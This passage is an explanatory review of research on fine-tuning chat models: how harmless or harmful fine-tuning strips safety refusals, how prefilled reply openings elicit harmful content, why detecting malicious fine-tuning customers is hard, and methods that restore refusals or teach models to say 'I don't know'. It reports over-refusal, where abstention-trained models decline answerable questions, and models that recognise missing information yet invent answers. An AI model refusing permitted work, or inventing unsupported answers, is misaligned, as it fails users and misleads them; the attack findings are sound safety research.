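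An account based on one fixed direction fits the results well but not completely. When the researchers retrained the probe for each weakened model, it recovered a median of 0.67 of the separation at the template token, compared with 0.38 without retraining. Some of the information had therefore moved to a different direction, which the account doesn't predict. The relation between lost separation and compliance also differed between models. Qwen3-32B retained 0.57 to 0.76 of the separation in runs that raised its compliance by 11 to 20 points, while five Gemma runs retained only 0.42 to 0.50 although compliance rose by at most 8 points.

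### Safety training and the first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) give the other account in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They argue that safety training mostly changes how a reply begins. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96% of its replies to harmful requests. When the researchers made the version without safety training start its replies with a short apology and refusal, the share of harmful replies fell from 69% to 2%, because text that begins with a refusal seldom goes on to help.

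The researchers also compared the probabilities the two versions gave to each token of a harmful answer. These differed greatly over the first few tokens and much less after that, so the safety-trained model is likely to continue a harmful answer once it has begun. When the researchers supplied the first five tokens of such answers, Llama-2-7B-Chat produced harmful content in 42% of cases.

Fine-tuning on harmless data may weaken refusals by changing how replies begin. Chat models learn to start ordinary replies with phrases such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", but examples in customers' datasets often go straight to the answer. The model gives these direct openings a low probability, so the first tokens have a high loss and cause large weight updates. Qi, Panda and colleagues suspect that these updates also disrupt the openings of refusals, which occupy the same positions.

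The timing is consistent with this explanation. In one of their runs, on a dataset of dialogue summaries, harmful compliance rose from 1.5% to 22.1% in the first ten updates and had reached only 25.5% after more than 600. Cao and colleagues likewise found that median retention at the template token had fallen to 0.50 after 25 updates (200 examples), in runs that ended at 0.45.

Better evidence comes from an attempt to protect the opening tokens. Qi, Panda and colleagues multiplied each token's contribution to the update by

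w = 2σ(β [log p(token) in the original model − log p(token) in the tuned model]),

where σ is the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The weight w starts at 1 and shrinks as the tuned model makes the token more probable than it was originally. A large β makes it shrink sooner, and the researchers used larger values for the first five tokens than for the rest. After training on the dialogue summaries, Llama-2's harmful compliance was 3.2% instead of 23.4%, while its summaries scored almost as well. The method even worked against 100 harmful examples, with a rate of 4.6% instead of 88.9%.

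The first-tokens account predicts that fine-tuning on harmless data should do its damage where the model computes the start of its reply, and Cao's group found the damage there. Guo and colleagues report that starting the reply with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" cut one fine-tuned Llama's rate of harmful compliance from 60% to 2%. It cut the rate only from 86% to 35% in another version, whose safety training had used 256 examples instead of 10,000.

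Guo's group also copied the final layer's activations from the safe model into the tuned one, just before the reply began, and recovered 97% of the original preference for a refusing first word. The 97% figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because those activations almost entirely determine the first word. Measurements by Cao's group suggest that the loss starts in earlier layers, since it was visible by the middle layers in five of their eight models.

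Neither account explains which datasets do harm. Solutions to school mathematics problems also begin without pleasantries, yet fine-tuning on them left refusals intact in every model but OLMo. The new measurements also stop at the start of the reply, so they can't show whether safety training had any effect later in it.

The training method partly determines how deep that effect goes. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training in stages suppressed unsafe text about three times as strongly as standard DPO, and that the difference persisted between the 20th and 100th tokens. Qi, Panda and colleagues trained Llama-2 to return to a refusal after a harmful start to its response. Harmless fine-tuning then removed fewer of its refusals, though fine-tuning on harmful examples could still remove them.

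A model's activations seem to carry information about harm deep into a reply, even when its behaviour does not reflect it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the tokens that open the assistant's turn partway through a reply and found that the activations at those tokens clearly showed whether the content was harmful, more so as the reply grew longer. A safeguard could use that signal, but harmless fine-tuning alters the activations at this kind of token, so the safeguard might need recalibrating for each fine-tuned model.

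### Losing "I don't know"

Safety refusal and epistemic abstention overlap inside models, and damage to one may affect the other. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) compared two models with edited versions that lacked the refusal direction. When asked to predict share prices and then criticise their predictions, the edited versions used fewer words expressing uncertainty, although stated confidence rose in one model and fell slightly in the other. The word-count analysis was exploratory, and the task had no unanswerable questions.

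*AbstentionBench*, by contrast, tests abstention directly. Kirichenko and colleagues assembled 20 datasets with more than 35,000 prompts, covering six reasons to abstain:

- nobody knows the answer;
- the question rests on a false premise;
- the answer may have changed since the model's training;
- the answer depends on personal opinion;
- the background lacks a necessary detail;
- the user's intention is unclear.

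For mathematics and science, the researchers deleted everything before the final question in existing problems, which gave them an unsolvable version of each solvable problem. A language model judged whether replies abstained, and it agreed with human annotators 88% of the time.

They used the benchmark to examine reasoning training, which teaches a model to write out many steps before answering. They compared a DeepSeek model with the Llama 3.3 70B model it came from, and a model called s1.1 with Qwen 2.5 32B. The reasoning versions gave more correct answers, but their abstention recall was 24% worse on average, and it dropped even in mathematics and science. Letting s1.1 reason for longer raised its accuracy further but did not improve its abstention, which got worse on one mathematics dataset.

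Kirichenko and colleagues also tracked abstention in one model, Tülu 3, through the stages of its training. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO improved abstention in most scenarios, but supervised fine-tuning sharply reduced it on questions with missing background. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers then reduced abstention.

The likely cause is that such training typically gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, while abstaining earns 0, so even a poor guess scores better. Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested this by training four models on competition mathematics and measuring abstention before and after. Although every training question came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" where appropriate, the trained models abstained on only 0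 to 16% of unanswerable questions, depending on the model and the test.

When the researchers replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and gave a point for abstaining on those, the three larger models abstained on 70 to 99% of unanswerable problems. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, barely changed on mathematics. Accuracy on answerable problems mostly fell by 5 percentage points or less, but by up to 10 on a set of 40 competition problems. Song and colleagues compared the same models before and after a known course of training, so their result is better evidence of a causal effect than comparisons between published models, which may differ in other ways.

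*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in more models. It compared reasoning models from six families with their ordinary counterparts on 500 questions from *AbstentionBench* and 500 school mathematics problems with one fact removed. The reasoning models were less reliable at abstaining than at answering, while the ordinary models were, overall, more reliable at abstaining. The reasoning models typically identified the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning but kept reasoning. Rewarding them for stopping at that point improved abstention by 14.7% on average and shortened the reasoning by 44%.

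As with harm, the relevant information appears during processing, but the reply doesn't reflect it. Reasoning models often write down their doubts and then give a definite answer anyway, as Kirichenko and colleagues also observed.

Ordinary supervised fine-tuning can have a similar effect when it teaches new facts. According to *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026), training a model to state facts it didn't learn in its original training also encourages it to answer questions it has no basis for answering. *SEAT* (2025) describes models that admitted ignorance about unfamiliar records but invented details after being fine-tuned on other records. Its analysis suggests that such training displaces the internal representations linked to abstention. That may be a deeper loss than the one Cao's group found for harm, or the same kind of change measured in a different place. The next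 section describes probes that detect missing premises, which offer one way to investigate.

### Telling attacks from ordinary customers

A company that sells fine-tuning cannot separate malicious customers from honest ones by setting a threshold on how many refusals a model loses, because accidental and deliberate losses overlap in size. Llama 3.1 complied with more harmful requests after fine-tuning on a hundred random Alpaca examples than Llama-2 did after fine-tuning on the ten openly harmful examples that Qi, Zeng and colleagues used. The models and judges differed, but the overlap is still clear.

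Inspecting the training data catches only careless attackers, because harmless-looking examples can also remove refusals. Results from Guo's group suggest that an attacker might not even need to choose those examples carefully. The activations don't reveal intent either. Cao and colleagues cite earlier work in which training on harmful examples also left the harm signal at the end of the request almost unchanged.

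Even a good detector would flag more honest jobs than malicious ones. If 100 jobs in every 100,000 were malicious, the auditing agent built by Egler, Schulman and Carlini would catch about 56 of them at a 1% false-alarm rate. It would also flag about 999 honest jobs, so about one in 19 flagged jobs would be malicious.

Examining the tuned model works better than guessing at the customer's motives. A provider can compare refusals before and after every job, and has to do so for each new model, because the same file can produce a passing model with one seed and a failing one with another. As a first check, the probe at the template token takes little compute, because it ranks fine-tuned versions of one model by how much refusal they have lost without generating any replies. Protecting the opening tokens during training worked against both harmful and harmless data in the experiments by Qi,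 Panda and colleagues, so a provider could use it without knowing which kind of data it had received. None of these checks measures epistemic abstention, so a customer would need a separate test with unanswerable questions to find out whether the model has stopped saying "I don't know".

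## Teaching a model to abstain from one unanswerable question

Most attempts to teach a model to say "I don't know" have used thousands of questions. Researchers find the questions the model gets wrong and train it to decline them. In November 2026, Li and Gu reported a large increase in abstention after training on a single question about the price of a phone call, which nobody could answer because it leaves out a price. This is a different problem from the one in the earlier work, which has to teach a model the limits of its own knowledge.

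### Relabelling what a model doesn't know

The older approach begins by testing what a particular model knows. In *Alignment for Honesty*, Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023) had Llama2-Chat-13B answer 8,000 trivia questions ten times each. If at least one of the ten answers was right, they counted the question as known and trained the model on one of its own correct answers. If all ten were wrong, they trained it to apologise and say it couldn't answer.

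They measured prudence, the share of questions the tuned model declines among those that neither it nor the original model answers correctly. They also measured over-conservativeness, the share it declines among questions the original model answered correctly. Training raised prudence from 0 to 48%, with over-conservativeness of 10%. A variant trained on all ten responses to each question, with an apology in place of each wrong one, reached 68% prudence and 16% over-conservativeness. On questions from another collection, that variant's over-conservativeness was 24%.

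The apologies caused the model to decline. When the researchers trained it on the same 8,000 questions with the correct answers instead, it almost never declined. Its accuracy on a set of very familiar questions also fell from 100% to 88%.

The best-known version of the recipe is R-Tuning. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) calls it broadly adopted and applies it by assigning "I don't know" to questions outside the model's knowledge. *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) mainly used a milder method, which kept the correct answer in every example and added "I am sure" if the model had got it right before fine-tuning or "I am unsure" if it hadn't. Three models trained this way declined 87 to 99% of questions that contradicted common sense or involved made-up concepts, compared with 1 to 35% for the same models after ordinary fine-tuning.

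*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) has the clearest example of a model losing correct answers when it learns to abstain. The researchers trained Google's PaLM 2-S on about 6,000 factual questions. Half were unknown to the model, meaning it had failed all 170 attempts at each. Replacing the training answers to the unknown half with "I don't know" raised the model's accuracy on the test questions it chose to answer from 43.0% to 61.8%, but it answered only 58.7% of the test questions. Out of every 100, it got about 36 right instead of 43, and 22 wrong instead of 57. Giving up 7 correct answers to avoid 35 wrong ones is worthwhile if a wrong answer does at least a fifth as much harm as a correct one does good.

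### A phone call without a price

Li and Gu's training question is how much a 36-minute payphone call would cost if the price drops to 20 cents a minute after 16 minutes. The last 20 minutes cost $4, but the question doesn't give the price of the first 16. It comes from a dataset of school mathematics problems with one fact removed. In the original problem, the first 16 minutes cost 25 cents each, so the answer is $8.

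Li and Gu measured how often Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model, identifies such a gap and answers anyway. Its written reasoning identified the problem in 316 of 404 unanswerable test questions, but it still gave an unsupported answer to 135 of those 316 (43%). One question was about the total cost of six weeks of physical therapy at $125 an hour. The model identified that the number and length of the sessions were missing, assumed one hour a week because a numerical answer seemed to be expected, and answered $750.

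Instructing Qwen3-4B in the prompt to abstain when a question is unanswerable raises its abstention on such questions from 47% to 75%. Li and Gu proposed training the model to behave as though it always had that instruction.

### How the training works

The method, AbstentionOPSD, is a form of on-policy self-distillation. The student receives only the question, while the teacher, a frozen copy of the original model, also receives the instruction. In each of the ten updates, the student generates 32 responses to the payphone question, and training moves its next-token probabilities at every position closer to the teacher's.

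The quantity to minimise is

loss = average over responses of (D₁ + D₂ + … + D_T) / T,

where T is the number of tokens in the response and Dₜ measures the disagreement at position t:

Dₜ = Σᵥ p(v | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) log [p(v | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) / q(v | c, x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)].

Here x is the question, c is the instruction, and y₁ to yₜ₋₁ are the tokens the student has already written. The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. The student gives token v the probability p, and the teacher gives it q.

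Suppose the student has just written that the price is missing and can continue with either "assume" or "cannot". The student gives these words probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, while the teacher gives them 0.2 and 0.8. Then D = 0.9 log(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.8), or about 1.15. If both gave the same probabilities, D would be 0 and the student would learn nothing from this position.

This measure is the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. "Reverse" means that the student's probabilities weight the sum, so the loss is largest where the student gives a high probability to a token that the teacher gives a low one. Training therefore mostly makes the student stop producing continuations that are unlikely under the teacher, such as an invented price. Because the student generates the text, the loss compares the two models at the points where the student starts to guess. Dividing by T stops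 a response of several thousand tokens from counting for more than a short one.

Li and Gu's description of the example as unlabelled is only partly accurate, as was the same description of the single prompt in *GRP-Obliteration*. The training uses no correct answer and no tag marking the question as unanswerable, but the researchers chose an unanswerable question and used the instruction to tell the teacher what to do with it.

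The student also received more feedback than "one example" suggests. The teacher supplied a full set of probabilities at every token of the student's 320 responses. The model's replies to unanswerable test questions averaged 4,500 tokens before training and 2,100 after. If the 320 responses were about as long, the teacher gave feedback at around a million positions.

### Results on 744 questions

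The test had 340 answerable and 404 unanswerable questions, none of them variants of a training question. Some were school mathematics problems with missing facts. The others came from *AbstentionBench* and covered mathematics, history and graduate-level science. The prompt contained only the question, except in the rows marked "instruction in the prompt". All figures are percentages.

| Model | Training | Answerable: correct | Unanswerable: abstained | Answerable: abstained |
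|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 90.6 | 47.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | None, instruction in the prompt | 90.3 | 74.8 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1,120 mixed questions | 90.0 | 76.7 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 672 unanswerable questions | 89.1 | 83.4 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | Payphone question only | 87.1 | 86.1 | 3.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 92.1 | 47.8 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | None, instruction in the prompt | 90.0 | 78.7 | 0.0 |
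| Qwen3-8B | 1,120 mixed questions | 91.5 | 79.0 | 0.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | Payphone question only | 89.1 | 85.9 | 2.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | None | 84.7 | 53.5 | 0.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | None, instruction in the prompt | 82.6 | 69.6 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1,120 mixed questions | 85.3 | 67.1 | 0.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Payphone question only | 83.8 | 64.1 | 0.3 |

Training on the payphone question made Qwen3-4B abstain on 158 more of the unanswerable questions and answer 12 fewer of the answerable ones correctly. The model also abstained more in subjects unrelated to phone bills. On graduate-level science questions with missing information, its abstention rate nearly tripled to 72.5%, though this set had only 40 questions.

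The comparison with 1,120 mixed questions is less surprising than it sounds because about two-fifths of them were answerable. The student and teacher already agreed on those, so they contributed almost nothing to the updates. When the researchers removed them, training on the remaining unanswerable questions gave an overall accuracy of 86.0%, compared with 86.6% for the payphone question. The difference is about four questions in 744, which is too small to show that one well-chosen question works better than several hundred, but the data support the claim that it works about as well.

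The better choice of model also depends on how common unanswerable questions are. They make up 54% of this test, probably a far higher share than most users ask. If every error counts equally, the 4-billion-parameter model trained on the payphone question beats the original only when more than about 8% of questions are unanswerable, and beats the model trained on 1,120 mixed questions only when more than about 24% are. Someone who minds invented answers more than missing ones would prefer the payphone-trained model even when unanswerable questions are rarer than that.

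The student also abstained more often than its teacher, the original Qwen3-4B with the instruction in its prompt. The teacher abstained on 75% of unanswerable questions and wrongly on 0.6% of answerable ones. Without the instruction, the student abstained on 86% and 3.2%, respectively, probably because abstaining was the right response in all 320 of its training attempts, so the data never trained it to answer. Li and Gu found that longer training raised false abstention further, especially on hard science questions, where not knowing the answer can look much like not having enough information.

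The smallest model did worse with one question than with the instruction or the full dataset. Its overall accuracy peaked at 80.4% after four updates, then fell to 73.1% after ten. Li and Gu attribute the decline to growing caution, but the final model wrongly abstained on only 0.3% of answerable questions, so caution explains little of it. Finding the best stopping point would require test questions with known answers.

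### Which questions teach abstention

Li and Gu repeated the training on Qwen3-4B with 16 other single questions, each for ten updates. The grouped rows below are averages.

| Training question | Unanswerable: abstained (%) | Answerable: abstained (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0 | 0.0 |
| Payphone, starting price missing | 86.1 | 3.2 |
| Payphone, starting price restored | 45.8 | 0.0 |
| Solvable arithmetic problem | 60.9 | 0.3 |
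| Solvable algebra problem | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Five vague questions without mathematics | 76.7 | 5.4 |
| Solvable question about a stated policy | 49.8 | 0.0 |
| Request to answer "a general question" | 76.2 | 0.6 |
| Two questions with the highest initial disagreement | 80.8 | 3.2 |
| Two questions near the middle | 82.3 | 6.6 |
| Two questions with the lowest initial disagreement | 48.3 | 0.0 |

The solvable twin is the best of these controls. It restores the sentence with the starting price and leaves the rest of the wording unchanged, and training on it had no effect on abstention. The amount of training, the subject and the phrasing therefore can't account for the original result. The arithmetic control is less clear-cut. Its question, about two people picking apples, is answerable, yet training on it raised abstention by 14 points. Li and Gu count it as a failure, which is fair compared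 with the 39-point rise from the payphone question, but a small part of the effect may not depend on missing information.

The training question didn't have to be mathematical. One of the five vague questions asks which option someone chose under an unstated rule. The request to answer "a general question", with no question attached, worked about as well as the 1,120 mixed questions and caused almost no false abstention. It may be the most efficient example in the study, although abstract prompts of this sort sometimes made the model reason without finishing.

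The last three rows report a test of whether initial loss can be used to choose examples before training. Li and Gu computed this loss on each of 679 questions labelled unanswerable and ranked the 599 on which the model finished all four trial responses. Across the six questions they trained on, higher initial loss always went with higher overall accuracy after training. The payphone question is an exception, since it ranked only 541st but led to higher accuracy than all six. Including it lowers the rank correlation from 1 to about 0.64. Initial loss seems useful for discarding bad examples but not for finding the best one.

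The two lowest-ranked questions appear to be answerable. One asks for the largest angle of a triangle in which one angle is twice the smallest and another is three times the smallest. Since the angles add up to 180 degrees, the answer is 90. The other asks for the smallest number of coins someone could have had before finding 53 more, if the new total is over 200 and divides evenly among eight bags. The smallest such total is 208, so the answer is 155. Li and Gu describe the low-ranked questions as intricate puzzles that the teacher hesitates to call unanswerable. If the teacher was right to hesitate, these two failures are further evidence that training on a question teaches abstention because the question lacks information, and the score was good at identifying mislabelled questions.

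### Effective rank and the direction of the updates

Li and Gu looked to the gradients to explain why training on a question about a phone call would change answers about history. A gradient has a number for each weight, showing how the loss would respond to a small change in that weight, and an update moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. The gradient for one weight matrix is a matrix of the same shape.

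One can split any matrix into a sum of simple patterns, each formed by multiplying one column of numbers by one row. The singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on, in decreasing order, give the strength of each pattern. The effective rank is

effective rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + …) / σ₁².

It equals 1 if a single pattern makes up the whole matrix, and 5 if five equally strong patterns do. With singular values of 10, 6 and 3, it is (100 + 36 + 9) / 100 = 1.45.

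For the payphone question, the gradient's median effective rank across the weight matrices was between 1.45 and 1.51 in all three models, although each matrix could hold a thousand or more patterns. In a typical matrix, the strongest pattern accounted for about two-thirds of the total. The gradient therefore specifies a simple change to the weights. This isn't peculiar to training on one example, since the gradient from a batch of other unanswerable questions had an even lower effective rank, 1.37.

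Two changes can both have a low rank and still differ, so the researchers also measured the cosine similarity between the gradients, which is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. The payphone gradient had a similarity of 0.81 with the gradient from the batch of unseen questions, and 0.91 in the last 12 of the model's 36 layers. So for small changes to the weights, training on the one question moves the model in nearly the same direction as training on many.

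This explanation is incomplete. The solvable twin's gradient had a similarity of 0.52 with the same batch, yet training on the twin taught the model nothing about abstaining. Across single questions, similarity only weakly predicted accuracy. The total weight change from training on the payphone question had a similarity of just 0.16 to 0.22 with the change from training on the full dataset. That is far more than chance would give in a space with billions of dimensions, but the two kinds of training clearly produced different weights. The gradients are therefore a better explanation of why the first update helps with other questions than of the final result.

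The same method gives a first indication of side effects. The payphone gradient was almost perpendicular to a gradient for solving mathematics problems (0.05) and to one for refusing harmful requests (−0.03), so a small step along it should barely affect either. Lim and colleagues' work on steering activations had suggested that changing epistemic abstention might disturb safety refusal, but it didn't in a small test here. Qwen3-4B refused 60 of 64 harmful requests before training and 63 afterwards, and it refused none of 64 harmless ones either time.

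### What the model already knew

A simpler possible explanation for why so little data was enough is that the original model's activations already distinguished unanswerable questions from solvable ones. Li and Gu trained probes on those activations to separate the two kinds. Given one random question of each kind, a probe scores the unanswerable one higher about 96% of the time. The same probes worked just as well on the model after training, so the information was present whether or not the model acted on it, as with harmful requests in the study by Cao and colleagues.

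Training changed what Qwen3-4B did after it recognised a problem. Before training, it answered anyway in 43% of the cases where it had recognised one. That rate fell to 15% after two updates, 9% after five and 4.5% after ten. In the physical therapy example, the trained model considered the same one-hour assumption, rejected it because the question didn't support it, and abstained.

This differs from the result in *SEAT*, which found that fine-tuning on new facts made models stop admitting ignorance and attributed the change to displaced internal representations. Applying a frozen probe before and after that kind of fine-tuning would show whether the information has moved or the model has merely stopped using it. If the model has merely stopped using it, a brief round of training like Li and Gu's might restore abstention.

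The method should work only on a model that already abstains more when told that it may, because the instructed copy is the only source of guidance. Li and Gu tested only Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters. They report that in early trials, models with a different kind of attention layer were more sensitive to the size of each update. They also expect the method to be of little use for factual errors where neither the activations nor the instructed copy shows any sign of doubt, which are the errors that relabelling thousands of trivia questions was meant to prevent.

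### Abstaining more and answering less

A model may also learn to abstain on one kind of question and become too cautious on another. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, October 2026) is a benchmark that can reveal this. It has 1,000 questions about the video game Minecraft, which a model answers using five passages retrieved from the game's wiki as it stood on 31 March 2025. That version of the wiki answers 700 of the questions. The other 300 concern later additions, such as the protection that copper horse armour gives. For these, the correct response is that the information is missing. A response that copper horse armour doesn't exist counts as an error, because the model has no basis for that claim.

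The researchers compared the three models trained to abstain with the Qwen2.5 models they came from. All figures are percentages, and the two approximate ones follow from the accuracy results.

| Model | Unanswerable: abstained | Answerable: attempted | Answerable: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 35.7 | about 98 | 49.1 |
| Trust-Align 3B | 89.3 | 43.6 | 22.7 |
| Abstain-R1 3B | 87.7 | 73.1 | 44.9 |
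| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.0 | about 96 | 57.9 |
| Trust-Align 7B | 89.7 | 42.7 | 24.5 |

The two Trust-Align models abstained on nearly 90% of the unanswerable questions but declined more than half of the answerable ones. The answerable questions they declined weren't especially hard, since the other models in the study averaged about 65% on them. Trust-Align trains models to answer only from the retrieved passages, not from memory, which is a stricter rule than the benchmark's. But retrieval found the right passage for 91% of the answerable questions, so following that rule would account for declining roughly 9% of them, not 56%.

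Abstain-R1 reduced attempts much less, but most of its gain in abstention came from its special prompt template. With that template, the untuned Qwen2.5-3B's abstention rose from 35.7% to 75.7% and its attempts fell to 75.9%. Training then raised abstention by another 12 points and lowered attempts by about 3, which is a fairly good trade-off.

Thakur and colleagues conclude that tuning moves models along a trade-off between abstaining and answering, but not beyond it. They draw the trade-off line from the best of 40 other configurations, many of them much larger models. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, abstained on 87.7% of the unanswerable questions while attempting 78.7% of the answerable ones. Both Qwen models were well short of that line before tuning, so Abstain-R1 improved for a model of its size by getting close to it. The Trust-Align training achieved less, since Gemini abstained almost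 as often as the Trust-Align models and attempted nearly twice as many answerable questions.

*DeclineCraft* tested the original Qwen3-4B but not AbstentionOPSD. With reasoning turned on, the original model abstained on 63% of the unanswerable questions when it had the wiki passages and on 13% without them. These questions are harder to recognise as unanswerable than the one about the payphone. A question about copper horse armour contains everything a knowledgeable player would need to answer it, and is unanswerable only because of a gap in the model's knowledge. The 3.2% false abstention that Li and Gu measured may therefore be a poor guide to how often their method would make a model wrongly abstain on questions of this kind.

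## Restoring safety refusals with one to a few hundred examples

Fine-tuning can restore a chat model's refusals with even less data than the small amount needed to remove them. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) repaired damaged models by fine-tuning them on one harmful request paired with a refusal. Another group later found that this repair fails on some more heavily damaged models. Researchers have used hundreds of examples to teach refusal to models that never had it.

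### One refusal, ten passes

Zhang and colleagues damaged four open-weight chat models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 by fine-tuning each on 100 harmful questions with compliant answers. To repair them, they trained each open-weight model for ten passes on one example, a question about getting around a system's security checks answered with a two-sentence refusal. GPT-4.1 received ten examples because OpenAI's service requires at least that many. The table shows the percentage of 330 harmful requests that each model complied with.

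| Model | Original | Damaged | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.0 | 95.2 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5 | 95.5 | 0.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 23.6 | 98.5 | 16.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.1 | 98.8 | 10.0 |
| GPT-4.1 (ten examples) | 0.0 | 96.4 | 0.0 |

The repair took a minute or two of processor time, and it worked about as well when the model had been fine-tuned on 500 or 1,000 harmful examples. It also reversed accidental damage from fine-tuning on dialogue summaries, lowering Llama 3.1's compliance with harmful requests from 30.9% to zero.

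After the repair, the models could still do the tasks their customers had trained them for. Llama 3.1, tuned on database queries mixed with harmful examples, scored 97.3% on the queries before the repair and 97.1% after. Using more safety examples barely improved safety and noticeably lowered the task score.

An attacker might anticipate the repair, so the researchers added the repair question, with a harmful answer, to the 100 harmful examples. Llama 3.1's compliance with harmful requests still fell to zero after the repair. This was a mild version of the attack, since the added example was only one of 101.

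### How the researchers chose the example

The repair example came from a pool of 256 harmful requests in 11 categories, with refusals that Llama-2 had written. The researchers chose it by solving one optimisation problem inside another. The inner problem is to fine-tune the damaged model on a selection w of the candidates. The outer problem is to find the selection that minimises

D(original, repaired) on harmful prompts + D(damaged, repaired) on task prompts + λ‖w‖².

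D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two models' output probabilities. The first term favours examples that make the repaired model respond to harmful requests as the original did, and the second favours examples that preserve the customer's task. The last term, weighted by λ, keeps the search stable. The search uses harmful prompts, task prompts and the original model, so the repair required more information than a single example.

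A defender may not need to repeat the search, because the same example worked on all the models. Other examples also worked if they were general enough. On Llama-2, three broadly worded requests, such as one asking how to cause damage, each reduced harmful compliance from 95.2% to 0.3% or less. Requests from a single category reduced it less, to between 0.6% (illegal activity) and 16.4% (malware). Li and Gu's request to answer "a general question" had been similarly effective at teaching abstention.

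### The low-rank safety gradient

Zhang and colleagues explain the repair by the low rank of the safety gradient, much as Li and Gu did for their own result. In the four open-weight models, the 20 strongest patterns in the gradient of a safety example accounted for 86 to 95% of the total, measured by squared singular values. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the gradient for a weight matrix is a sum of one rank-one matrix per token, so any short example produces a gradient of fairly low rank, whatever its subject. The published figures cover only safety examples.

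The researchers also compared the gradients of three single examples with the average gradient of the whole pool. Their main directions overlapped by 0.75 to 0.94, where 1 means that one set of directions contains the other. But an average gradient that spans many directions would overlap with almost anything on this measure.

An experiment on the weights is more convincing. The researchers took the gradient of one safety example, kept only its k strongest patterns, and changed the weights directly:

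new weights = old weights − αη(σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + … + σₖuₖvₖᵀ).

Each uvᵀ is one pattern, σ is its strength, η is the learning rate and α sets the size of the correction. Between 20 and 50 patterns were enough to restore safety to roughly its original level. With α below 0.8, the model still complied with many harmful requests. Above 1.2, it began to refuse harmless ones and did worse at its task. Over-refusal therefore seems to lie further along the same direction that restores safety.

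The paper also proves a bound on the number of training steps:

t = O(r · (ℓ/μ) · log[(L₀ − L*)/ε]).

L₀ is the starting loss, L* the lowest possible loss and ε the remaining gap. The effective rank of the loss's curvature is at most r, the loss's steepest curvature is at most ℓ, and μ measures how quickly the gradient grows away from the optimum. The number of parameters doesn't appear in the bound, which fits the finding that Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters all recovered within ten passes. However, the bound only describes how fast a model learns the training example and doesn't explain why learning one refusal brings back the others.

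A likelier reason is that the damaged model still has most of what it needs to refuse. Guo and colleagues decoded each layer's activations as if they came from the last layer, and compared the highest score for a refusing first word with the highest score for a complying one. In a Llama model damaged by fine-tuning on harmless data, the refusal score still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and ended higher, so a repair only has to make the refusal score end higher instead.

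### Where the repair fails

Guo and colleagues found a similar effect. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples weakened the safety of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, ten safety examples reduced harmful compliance to zero. Fifty were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000 harmless examples. One repaired Llama model's score fell 10.6 percentage points on a yes-or-no reading test, but most other scores held steady or rose.

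In *TRACE*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) compared the one-example repair with their own method. They damaged two models with three sets of harmful data, using full fine-tuning for five passes. The table shows the percentage of replies to harmful requests that were safe, so higher is better.

| Harmful examples | Llama-3.1-8B, damaged | Llama-3.1-8B, repaired | Qwen3.5-9B, damaged | Qwen3.5-9B, repaired |
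|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18 | 100 | 3 | 36 |
| 500 | 10 | 67 | 5 | 53 |
| 1,000 | 11 | 13 | 2 | 2 |

The first Llama result confirms the original finding, but the last contradicts it, since Zhang's group had fully repaired the same model after an attack with 1,000 harmful examples. The two groups used different harmful data, test prompts and judges, and a group with a competing method has little reason to tune a rival's settings carefully. Still, a defender can't choose the attacker's data. Longer attacks also weakened the repair. When the attack on Qwen with 100 examples ran for 30 passes instead of five, the share of safe replies after repair fell from 36% to 23%.

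How well safety can be restored may also depend on the method that damaged it. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) reports that retraining on a safety dataset usually restored part of a model's safety but made the model slightly less useful. For models damaged with DPO or IA3 (which trains even fewer weights than LoRA), retraining sometimes made the replies less safe.

Zhang's group did not fine-tune the repaired models again, but an experiment by Guo and colleagues suggests what would happen. They gave undamaged models extra safety training on 256 or 10,000 examples, which brought harmful compliance to zero, and then fully fine-tuned them on 100 harmless examples. Llama's harmful compliance rose to 86% with 256 safety examples and 60% with 10,000, compared with 75% for a Llama without the extra training. Qwen's rose to 72% and 68%. If 10,000 refusals gave so little protection, a repair with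 one is unlikely to last. Fine-tuning with LoRA raised the rate less, to 25% and 11% in Llama and to at most 2.5% in Qwen.

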